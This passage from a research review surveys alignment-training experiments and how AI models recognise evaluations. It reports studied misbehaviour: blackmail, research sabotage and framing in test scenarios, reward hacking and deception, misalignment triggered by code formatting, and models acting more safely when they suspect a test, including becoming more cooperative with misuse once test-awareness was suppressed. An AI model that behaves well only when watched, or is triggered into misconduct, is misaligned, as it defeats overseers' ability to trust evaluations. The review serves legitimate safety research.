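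The size of the speed-up is less clear. The introduction describes the reduction in misbehaviour as substantial, while the results section calls the improvement "small but significant". The second description is safer to rely on because it accompanies the training curves. The experiment also changed tools and system prompts together, so it can't show which change helped. Some of the new system prompts described circumstances in which the harmful request might be acceptable. Those edits don't quite change only the context, because a good enough reason can also change the right answer.

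Other experiments show how readily a model can tie its behaviour to a setting. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% computer code with deliberate security flaws and 80% harmless chat. Training on such code alone can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. After training on the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt told it to format its answer like code. Training on the flawed code first and then on up to 10,000 harmless chats left the same kind of hidden problem.

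In the mixed data, the format of the prompt predicts whether the answer will be malicious, much as "horror" predicts a bad review. Adding more chat data improves average behaviour but leaves this correlation in place. Adding good answers to code-like prompts would weaken it directly, though Dubiński and colleagues did not test this. They note that a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues also found context-dependent misbehaviour in a model after it was trained on human preferences.

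### Near-copies against distant advice

Kutasov and colleagues also tried training on situations that closely resemble the test. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it. The researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not use the unethical method, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

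| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with better reasoning in the answers | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, enlarged | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The better reasoning came from adding an instruction such as "You are deeply committed to honesty" while the model was writing its answers, then removing it before training. The model declined the bait in both sets of near-copies, but in the second set it was more likely to explain why, and that made far more difference than the thousands of correct actions alone.

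In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma. For example, the security architect of a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act more often without human approval. Claude discusses the trade-offs and says that the people responsible should decide. The AI has no tempting action to take, yet this dataset matched the large set of near-copies with about a twenty-eighth of the tokens.

Training on the near-copies also did not reduce misalignment in automated audits that Anthropic had kept separate from the training data. The advice model did best on an older version of those audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on near-copies, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those in its training.

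This result is discouraging for anyone who varies one feature at a time. The near-copies changed the company, the goal and the temptation, and every answer contained the right action. But they all had an AI agent, a strong goal and a planted opportunity, so a model could learn to behave well only in scenarios with that structure. Adding thousands more scenarios of this kind would leave the structure unchanged, just as deleting "horror" from a thousand more reviews would change only that one word.

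The quality of the answers in the advice data seems to explain most of the gain on the tests themselves, while the unfamiliar situations may explain why the gain extended to the audits. The last step in making the data was to have Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should think and behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, hardly better than with no added data, even though the situations were still varied.

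### Supplying the reasons directly

When the same good behaviour fits several goals, another option is to tell the model which goal the behaviour is meant to express. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a model on identical chats expressing preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on synthetic documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

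A situation that offered something cheap but foreign would separate the two goals. Here, training on documents separated them without such a situation. In a more serious test, training on documents and then on simple chats lowered misbehaviour in agentic scenarios from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on chats that included reasoning, without the documents, lowered it to 48% and 14%. With enough of these chats, the second model did as well as it had with documents and simple chats.

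Kutasov and colleagues found a similar benefit from documents about the constitution combined with stories about admirable AIs, which cut blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a negative result. It compared a model similar to o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose well with another trained on documents in which they choose badly. The two models differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently on realistic chats, and not on average on agentic tasks. The results could conflict because the OpenAI documents described choices in set scenarios and did not explain a particular model's principles, or because the experiment included no safety training.

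OpenAI has had more success with rewards. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that test traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. They mixed a small amount of this data into otherwise standard reinforcement learning. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and reward hacking, the model did better than one trained with the same amount of compute but without this data.

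Like Crome, this approach specifies what should stay the same instead of listing the contexts that shouldn't matter. It also seems to need training data from fewer contexts than one might expect. A model trained on the traits only in health conversations improved on tests of deception and reward hacking outside health, and a model trained without any health or science conversations still improved on health. However, the number of benchmarks doesn't show how large the gains were, and the conversations may have varied in many ways besides their subject.

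### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on invented situations, and a model that can tell them from real ones could learn to behave well only in the invented ones. The signs that a situation is invented are like the traces that editing leaves in data, except that a capable model can reason about them.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed developers scored highest in its family. These scores measure whether a model can recognise tests when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted. But *EvalDetectBench*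 also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Sonnet 4.5 is one of only two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of its tests. This may have taught it to recognise tests, though neither report isolates that cause.

It is harder to establish whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. That gap could arise because the most obviously dangerous tasks also look the most artificial. In one case, the model suspected a simulation and reasoned that the "correct" response might be to refuse, but it still poured chemicals.

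Intervening on the model gives better evidence. *Evaluation Awareness*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an experiment that suppressed the model's internal signals of being tested. The model became more cooperative with people who wanted to misuse it, so at least some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting a test. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. This kind of check is limited because the suppression may leave other traces of the suspicion in place.

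One way to address the problem is to start from real conversations. One OpenAI test for deception takes ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed and has the model write a new final turn. But real conversations rarely contain the drastic choices that matter most, and a model may be right to find such a choice suspicious.

Another approach is to treat signs that a situation is a test as one more irrelevant cue, and train the model to behave the same way with and without them. Standard consistency training could teach the model to stop mentioning that a situation looks like a test while still behaving differently because of it. Rate matching doesn't directly reward that omission, and it doesn't require a perfectly clean prompt. But Imran and colleagues tested it only on hints in multiple-choice questions, and someone would still have to write pairs of situations that differ only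 in how realistic they are.

### What it would take to do this at scale

Language models have made the list of features much easier to write. For its synthetic documents, Anthropic has Claude propose about a hundred types of document, divide each into subtypes and write several documents for each, which gives thousands of starting points. The same method works for conversations. But the list is still limited to what the generator produces or its designers think of. For example, Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 included almost no tool use until tests exposed the gap, even though tool use was a well-known feature.

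Making the edits believable takes more work. The instructions that Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude mostly describe what made earlier prompts look artificial. Too many system prompts began with "You are", and some described tools the model could see it didn't have, so it rejected the premise. Users introduced themselves by name and wrote long, tidy messages. A person had to notice each of these possible signs of a synthetic situation before Claude could remove it.

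The hardest requirement is a trusted judgement of what the model should do in each new situation. Consistency training avoids this by using the model's own answer to the clean prompt as the target, which works only when that answer is already good and the cue is irrelevant. A person's age or sex, for example, should not affect advice on a cover letter but may well affect advice on chest pain. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) therefore labels about 2,500 pairs of prompts by whether the demographic detail changes what a correct answer requires, following a policy written with experts in the relevant fields. Applying one policy to one kind of feature is manageable, but each new kind of decision, such as when an AI agent should report its employer or disobey an instruction, requires a new policy.

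Automated judges are least reliable in the situations where they are most needed. When Kutasov and colleagues selected training transcripts using the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, the result was even worse than the 15% they got from removing the transcripts where the AI gave in to the temptation. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at identifying the right behaviour in such settings. Minimax regret would magnify these errors, as it would with any faulty reward.
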